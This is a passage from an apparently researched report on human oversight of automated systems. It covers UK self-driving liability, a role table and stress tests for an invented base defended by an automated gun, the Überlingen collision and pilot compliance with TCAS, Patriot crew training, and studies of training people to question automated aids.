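The user-in-charge normally loses their protection when the time to take over runs out. But the UK Parliament kept the protection for offences that result from the car's failure to deal safely with a missed handover. A user who does take over is also protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, unless their own driving then falls below a careful and competent standard. This would prevent a company from handing control to the driver half a second before a crash and then blaming them.

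The records matter because the accused must prove that they were a user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. If they instead argue that the car failed to cope with a missed handover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An authorisation must therefore make it possible to tell which self-driving feature, if any, was on at any moment.

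These liability rules are not yet in force. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, but much of the Act still depends on further regulations (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). Parliament must approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any car, and in October the government was still considering responses to its draft (techUK, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The draft leaves handovers to later rules (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

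For now, the person in the driver's seat may still be responsible for everything. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, under an older licence for private hire cars. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, notes that the licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. The driver has full authority to take the wheel, but their ability to do so depends on how well they can stay alert when they seldom need to intervene, as it did for the Uber operator in Tempe.

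### A role table for the base

The base commander can use the same ideas to write a table of roles. In this version the operator is in the loop, and the order is weapons tight.

| Function | Who acts | Who may override | Default on silence | Who answers | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the sensors usable | Maintainer | Duty officer, by declaring a sensor blind | A sensor counts as blind after a missed check | Maintainer | Checks, faults and warnings |
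| List friendly flights | Duty officer | Base commander | The screen marks the list as out of date and the gun holds | Duty officer | Each entry and its time |
| Label objects | Classifier | Operator | An unlabelled object triggers an alert | Base commander, for accepting the threshold | Score, threshold and software version |
| Watch for threats without an alert | Operator | Duty officer, by ordering another look | Duty officer takes the watch if the operator doesn't answer a prompt | Operator | Which video was on the screen |
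| Approve a shot | Operator | Duty officer, by stopping it | Gun holds | Operator | Video, time available and decision |
| Sound the siren | Alert system, or anyone on the base | Operator or duty officer, by dismissing the alert | Siren sounds after 10 seconds | Whoever dismisses the alert | Alert, dismissal and reason |
| Hand over the watch | Outgoing operator | Incoming operator, by refusing | Outgoing operator keeps the watch | Outgoing operator, until the other accepts | Both confirmations |
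| Change the mode or threshold | Base commander | Higher headquarters | Old settings stay | Base commander | Old and new settings, and the reason |

The gun and the siren have opposite defaults because an unnecessary shot may kill someone, while an unnecessary siren wakes people up. If the operator is absent when a drone appears at 20 metres a second, the gun holds fire, but the siren still sounds and gives people about 35 seconds to take cover. Too many sirens would lead people to ignore them, so the operator can dismiss an alert before the siren sounds.

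The contractor doesn't appear in the table because it does nothing during the watch. It should answer to the commander for the accuracy of the error rates it reports, and the commander should answer for accepting a threshold after seeing those rates.

The last column has more than one use. *Models for responsibility assignment* recommends attaching evidence to each duty, so that whoever judges a failure can tell whether the person did what others could expect of them. For example, a recording of the operator's screen can show that the operator was looking at another base because two alerts had arrived together.

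### Testing the table

A table can look complete until something goes wrong, so the commander should try it on awkward cases.

If the link to the control room fails, the gun holds fire and every hostile drone gets through. *Models for responsibility assignment* calls a critical duty with no backup "fragile". The duty officer therefore needs a firing console on the base, the training to use it and a written rule that authority passes to them when the link fails.

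The transfer can create a gap, because the operator may think the duty officer has taken over while the duty officer is still waiting for the link to return. The designers of an experimental car avoided a similar gap by making the automation keep control until it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. At the base, authority should move only when the duty officer presses a button to accept it, and both screens should show the change. Until then, the gun should hold fire and the siren should sound on any alert. Because a frozen picture of an empty sky looks safe, the operator's screen also needs to show when the picture has frozen.

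A shift change can leave the incoming operator with duties that nobody has mentioned. The outgoing operator may know that fog has blinded the camera or that the commander lowered the threshold at midnight. The incoming operator should have to acknowledge each open fault and changed setting before taking the watch. The British Act protects a driver who could not reasonably have known that the government had withdrawn a car's authorisation. The base should likewise not blame an operator for relying on a setting that somebody changed without telling them.

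The table above doesn't cover conflicting orders. Suppose the operator's supervisor in the control room says to fire, while the duty officer says to hold. The supervisor writes the operator's performance reviews but doesn't appear in the table. The commander should add a rule that a stop from the duty officer overrides any order to fire from the control room, and the supervisor must agree to it in advance. Airlines also decide beforehand whether a crew should obey an air traffic controller or a collision warning. The rule will sometimes cause a miss when the duty officer is wrong, but an argument over the radio could also cause one.

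The hardest test is a fast drone. The gun must fire before the drone has covered the first 900 metres after detection, and the classifier uses up 15 seconds of that time. If the drone flies at v metres a second, the time left after the alert is

900/v − 15 seconds.

That gives 30 seconds at 20 metres a second, about 12 at 33 and 8 at 39. If the operator needs 12 seconds to check the video and the flight list, the table doesn't work for drones faster than about 33 metres a second. With the operator in the loop, the gun holds fire and the drone gets through. If the operator is on the loop instead, the gun fires after 8 seconds at a drone flying at 39 metres a second, 4 seconds before the operator can veto the shot.

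Planning around an average would make this worse. Suppose operators take 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds and a bell-shaped spread. Only about 9% of their decisions would come within 8 seconds. Operators would need about 17 seconds for 95% of their decisions to be in time, which limits the drone's speed to 28 metres a second. The commander should measure these times at night with several alerts on the screen, because an operator who knows a test is coming will probably be quicker.

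To gain the missing 4 seconds, the base could detect a drone about 160 metres farther away or classify it in 11 seconds instead of 15. If it can do neither, the commander has to either let the gun fire automatically at fast objects in airspace closed to friendly aircraft and answer for every such shot, or have it hold fire and answer for the drones that get through. Either way, the operator shouldn't answer for failing to use a veto that was never available. The base would also have to remove the siren's 10-second delay, because it would leave people less than 6 seconds to take cover.

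### When the written rules don't fit

Rules cover only what their writers thought of. They might not cover a hostile drone flying directly behind a police drone, or police using the closed airspace to rescue someone. In such cases, an operator can fail by following a rule that no longer makes sense, or by abandoning one without knowing what it was meant to prevent. Adding a row for every possibility won't solve this, because nobody can search a hundred rows in 30 seconds.

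It is better to write down who decides when no rule fits. *Models for responsibility assignment* describes a junior doctor who treats patients at night but must call a more experienced colleague when a case is beyond them. At the base, the operator could refer an unusual object to the duty officer, who may depart from the table but must report why afterwards. This works only if the duty officer answers quickly, so the default for an object nobody understands still needs to be the least harmful option.

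The objection also has less force against failures that people can foresee, such as those caused by fog, a dead link or a tired operator. The Patriot crews at Dhahran, for example, needed only a simple instruction about restarting the system.

More seriously, a column headed "who answers" could give investigators a convenient scapegoat. A commander could fill it with junior people and create the moral crumple zones that Elish describes. Answering for a task must therefore mean explaining what happened, without accepting blame in advance. If a person follows a procedure that fails for reasons outside their control, *Models for responsibility assignment* allows that the blame may belong to whoever designed the procedure or authorised its use. The table should therefore also name the person who approved it.

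The people named in the table should also be able to object to a duty they can't carry out. If the operator reports in writing that 8 seconds isn't enough, the commander must change the arrangement or refuse in a signed statement. After a wrongful engagement, investigators could see who knew that the veto didn't work and who decided to rely on it.

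## Can training turn written roles into stable habits?

A role table is useful only if people still follow it when an alarm sounds. Aviation is one of the few fields where this can be checked, because regulators wrote a rule for conflicting instructions, airlines trained pilots to follow it, and researchers later measured how often they did.

Airliners carry a collision-warning system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first announces "traffic". If the danger grows, it issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

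### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger plane and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths over southern Germany at the same altitude, about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs what each crew heard.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
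|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb", just as the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "descend", and the crew soon does |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says: climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
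| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot points this out again | |

The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. The copilot was right both times, but he was sitting behind the commander and had no official function on that flight. The airline's documents listed the pilot in the left seat as the Tupolev's commander, while the Russian aviation ministry's listed the instructor in the right seat. BFU considered the instructor to be in command.

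The commander, the instructor and the copilot had all received TCAS training within the previous two years, but BFU found that the rules themselves were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's aviation blog article *Überlingen*, the pilot's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. More practice with contradictory rules might have made both crews react faster without getting them to agree on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The controller had also noticed the danger too late. He was working alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years.

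BFU concluded that the only procedure allowed should be to follow TCAS. It reasoned, in a passage reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Investigation Report May 2004*, that checking with the controller could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply. A crew that does the opposite of what TCAS instructs also defeats the other crew's correct response. FlightGlobal reported that BFU asked ICAO, the UN's aviation body, to require pilots to obey the TCAS advisory whatever the controller says. MiGFlug dates ICAO's change to November 2003. The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

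### How often do pilots comply?

Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow an advisory correctly range from 1% to 62%. The lower estimates come from *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The radar figures come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), which examined 1,176 advisories issued over a year in Europe's busiest airspace.

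| How researchers measured it | Advisories not followed correctly |
|---|---|
| Keyword searches of incident databases | 1% in Europe, 4% worldwide |
| Survey of pilots, 2017 | About 11% |
| Data on en-route flights, 2011 | About 35% |
| Radar after 8 seconds, allowing time to react | 45% |
| Radar after 8 seconds, with no allowance | 62% |

Much of the spread comes from what counts as following. Suppose a pilot climbing at 1,000 feet a minute hears "descend". The standard allows 5 seconds to react and then expects a steady push of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet a minute every second. The lowest descent rate that counts as compliance is 1,200 feet a minute, so the pilot needs

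5 + (1,000 + 1,200)/483 ≈ 9.6 seconds.

A pilot who had done everything properly would fail a check made after 8 seconds with no allowance. With the allowance, 55% of pilots complied and another 31% responded in the right direction but too weakly. The remaining 14% did nothing, went the wrong way or responded too strongly. This is close to the 11% in the survey, so perhaps many pilots who responded weakly thought they had complied.

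Even so, compliance was poor for a rule with so few exceptions. For plain "climb" and "descend" instructions, full compliance never exceeded 33% by either method, even after 16 seconds. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, business and military pilots. The shortfall matters because aircraft had more vertical distance between them when pilots followed advisories correctly.

### Trusting one's eyes over the machine

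Radar data can't show why a pilot didn't follow an advisory, but 131 pilots gave a reason in the survey, which drew 3,800 responses. In 45% of these cases, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their eyes. In 15% the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were too close to the ground. Only five pilots cited a contradictory instruction from a controller, the conflict that the rule was meant to settle.

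The rule may therefore have largely worked, although the survey has no figures from before 2003 for comparison, but it hasn't eliminated the problem. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the findings with later incidents added, describes a business jet over Switzerland in 2011 whose crew followed a controller's order to descend when the TCAS instruction was to climb. The jet passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an airliner. Both pilots were managers at their company, and investigators could not explain the decision.

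Pilots can be tempted to ignore the advisory when they see the other aircraft. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered it. In another 2011 incident, a Finnair crew kept a second airliner in sight and continued descending despite an instruction to climb. The other crew had been descending as instructed, and TCAS had to reverse their instruction to a climb.

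Pilots get little practice responding to real advisories. EUROCONTROL cites estimates of one advisory for every 5,500 to 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might receive one every seven or eight years. Nearly all the practice has to come from a simulator, where pilots may know that an advisory is coming. Among pilots who reported an advisory that they hadn't followed precisely, 58% said that instructors warned them before such drills, compared with 46% of those who had followed theirs.

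*TCAS RA not followed*, a poster by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, states that realistic, unannounced drills make non-compliance less likely. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because an airline that surprises its pilots in the simulator may also train them better in other ways.

### Making the rule easier to obey

Engineers have also changed TCAS to suit the way pilots behave. An older version announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when a crew needed to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus pilot who responded by climbing much faster and nearly hit another aircraft. The newer version announces "level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

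If one crew is not following its instruction and both aircraft are moving the same way, as at Überlingen, the newer version of TCAS can also reverse the instruction to the other crew. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the original advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the aircraft are closest.

Airbus offers a function that helps the autopilot or the pilot follow an advisory correctly. EUROCONTROL's study identified this kind of function as the crew's only defence that could reduce the harm after someone failed to follow an advisory correctly. If a task requires the same precise response every time, automating that response may work better than more training.

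That option is less attractive for the gun at the invented base. A pilot who hears "climb" should nearly always climb, but the gun's operator has to notice when the classifier is wrong, and training people to doubt a machine at the right moment differs from training them to obey it consistently.

### What Patriot crews had practised

Air-defence crews need to be able to doubt at the right moment, an ability the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. Major General Michael Vane, whose complaint led to the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who led the inquiry, found that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. People who knew the work told his team that the crews' certificate was really a learner's permit.

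Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain why drills were not enough. An expert with little time recognises a pattern, recalls what worked before and quickly imagines how it would turn out this time, rather than listing and scoring the options. A crew that has practised only with correctly labelled tracks has no pattern for a mislabelled one, so it can rely only on the computer's label. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a fully automatic one, even if the rules require a human decision.

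Hawley and Mares proposed training in two stages. Crews would first build "routine expertise" by practising ordinary air battles, with few ambiguities, until they could handle them reliably. They would then build "adaptive expertise" through confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed them on. The details matter as much as the stages:

- Instructors should have recent experience of the job and be able to teach it.
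- Trainees should learn why a decision was wrong, soon enough to try again.
- A group should see a scenario no more than about three times, because after that trainees learn to game it.
- Trainees should move on when they reach the standard, not when the time runs out.

Replaying the 2003 accidents in training would not be enough, since the next false track will probably look different. The training also should not make crews distrust every alarm, because an operator who does will let real missiles through.

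Such training takes a long time. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. This is a rule of thumb that wasn't measured on Patriot crews. If it is roughly right and a posting lasts three years, the Army gets about one year of expert work from each person before moving them on.

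### What the Army changed

The Army had an early chance to apply these ideas when it tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems from 2003. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched the test unit prepare. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives, so the preparation would have seemed to be going well to anyone who only counted finished courses.

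Hawley describes the next few years in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the Patriot fires only if an operator explicitly consents to each engagement. This was a better safeguard than putting launchers on standby, which had failed to prevent the second shootdown. His team also demonstrated intensive practice with feedback, using soldiers from an operational unit. He reports good results but gives no figures, and his own team had developed the method.

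The air-defence community accepted the equipment from that demonstration but largely ignored the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. Units could acquire stand-alone trainers, but the Army did not rebuild its courses around them. Soldiers also kept changing jobs before they had mastered them. After a later trial, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, similarly found that the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

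By 2017, Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification. Courses included incidents like those of 2003, but they were not much longer than before, and crews still rotated too soon. In tests of new software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to handle the kinds of incidents they had studied better than unexpected events in general, although Hawley doesn't publish error rates that would allow a comparison of crews before and after the changes.

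### Letting trainees see the machine fail

A laboratory can test part of Hawley's proposal under more controlled conditions. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterward.

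Trainees who had been shown a failure still didn't check everything they needed to, and some still followed a wrong diagnosis. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The results still support showing trainees a failure rather than only warning them about one, which fits Skitka's finding that instructing crews to verify an aid's directions made no significant difference.

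At the base, the commander could hide a drone from the classifier in one drill and, on another night, make the classifier label a police drone as hostile. The operator needs both kinds of practice because learning to search a quiet screen for missed drones doesn't necessarily teach someone to question an alarm. The experiment also measured people soon after training, so it can't show how long the extra caution would last through months of correct alarms.

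### Teaching people to speak up

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the right instruction but could not get the crew to follow it. Crew resource management, a form of training that began in aviation, is meant to prevent this by teaching crews to share information, divide work and question each other. Crews often practise it by flying a full simulated flight together. The Boeing pilots had regularly done such exercises, while nobody in the Tupolev's crew had done one in a simulator. BFU records this difference in training, but a comparison of two crews in one accident can't show that it decided the outcome.

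The evidence for this training is weaker for the outcomes that matter most. O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations in 2008 and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, with a smaller effect on knowledge. Salas and colleagues (2001) had earlier reviewed 58 evaluations in aviation and found that people liked the training, learned from it and generally behaved better afterwards, but they could not determine whether it made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that an airline that has one every ten years would need many decades to show that a course had halved the rate.

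Some organisations require junior staff to challenge a superior. Under the "two-challenge rule", a person who raises a concern twice without a satisfactory answer must take stronger action, such as taking over or calling someone more senior. In a 2009 study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists learned the rule after one simulated case and challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in the next. They may have improved partly because they had already done one simulation.

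A randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues (2016) was less encouraging. Practising anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up spoke up no more than colleagues who hadn't yet attended. Knowing they should challenge a surgeon may not be enough when the surgeon is present and might be right. Neither experiment measured harm to patients.

A two-challenge rule might also be too slow for a weapon. The Tupolev's copilot twice pointed out the instruction to climb, but the two warnings were 25 seconds apart and the second came only 8 seconds before the collision. The operator at the base has 30 seconds in total. The rule in the role table, under which one "stop" from the duty officer overrides an order to fire, suits that situation better because the duty officer doesn't have to persuade anyone. The duty officer still needs to practise saying it to people of higher rank.

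### New military programmes

Armed forces are now preparing people to work with much more capable machines than the Patriot. In June 2025, the US Air Force activated an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada to work out how pilots should use uncrewed jets that fly alongside them. In December 2025, the US Army created a career field for officers who specialise in AI, and it opened the field to applicants the following month. Training for these officers focuses on building and maintaining AI systems, so it may do little for an operator who has to supervise one.

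Neither programme is known to have published results on whether its people catch more of a machine's mistakes. The number of graduates or completed exercises would not measure this, as the Patriot unit's experience in 2006 showed.

### Keeping the habit

What people learn in even a good course fades, and real alarms are usually too rare to refresh it. Regular drills are the obvious remedy, and the pilot survey slightly supports them. About 90% of pilots who had followed their advisory said they were tested every year, compared with 84% of those who hadn't. Since the difference is small and most of the pilots who hadn't complied also reported yearly tests, what happens in a drill probably matters more than whether it takes place.

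People also have to check the settings. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of about 122,000 European flights over two weeks had TCAS in a mode that announces traffic but never issues an instruction. They think most of the crews had selected it by mistake. Training pilots to follow TCAS instructions doesn't help when the system is set not to give any, and an operator who is wrong about which mode a gun is in can't properly veto a shot.

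Changes to the equipment can make an old habit wrong. If the contractor's next classifier stops confusing birds with drones, an operator who has learned to dismiss small, slow objects may dismiss a real threat. Hawley's team found that nearly every change to the Patriot's design also changed how crews had to use it, and therefore what they had to learn. This is a strong practical reason to retrain crews after each significant update, although none of these studies compared retrained crews with crews who only received the new software.

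Blame-free reporting should help commanders find such problems. The accident investigators at Überlingen worked under a German law that makes prevention their only purpose and excludes assigning blame. But reports miss a great deal, as shown by the gap between 1% in the incident databases and 45% or more on radar. Flight recorder data would be better evidence, and EUROCONTROL recommends using them to monitor compliance and give crews feedback. Michalski and Drozdowski note that outsiders seldom get those data, partly because of commercial and legal concerns. Neither study tested whether pilots comply more often when they can report a mistake without punishment.

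Commanders also need to treat similar mistakes consistently. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system, then its board recommended reprimanding a tactical director for not stopping an engagement. A crew that saw this might reasonably conclude that it was safest to do as little as possible. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing units whose commanders handled the same error differently.

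Staff rotation and pressure for speed can undo the benefits of training. Hawley and his colleagues saw Patriot units lose expertise to rotation for years, though they did not compare those units with others that kept their crews together. Hawley and Mares also warn against fitting training into whatever time the schedule leaves. A base that receives its gun quickly may have a working weapon months before it has a competent operator. Until the operator is competent, it would be sensible to require explicit consent before the gun fires.

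The base commander could easily test some of this. Half of the operators could get unannounced drills and the other half the usual scheduled ones, with the gun disconnected and the duty officer watching the real sky. Both groups would then face staged drones that the classifier had missed. About 80 staged drones per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between catching 85% and catching 66%, which is roughly the gap between the students who searched circuit boards alone and those who followed a robot. The commander should repeat the test six months later, with different drones and whoever is on the shift by then.
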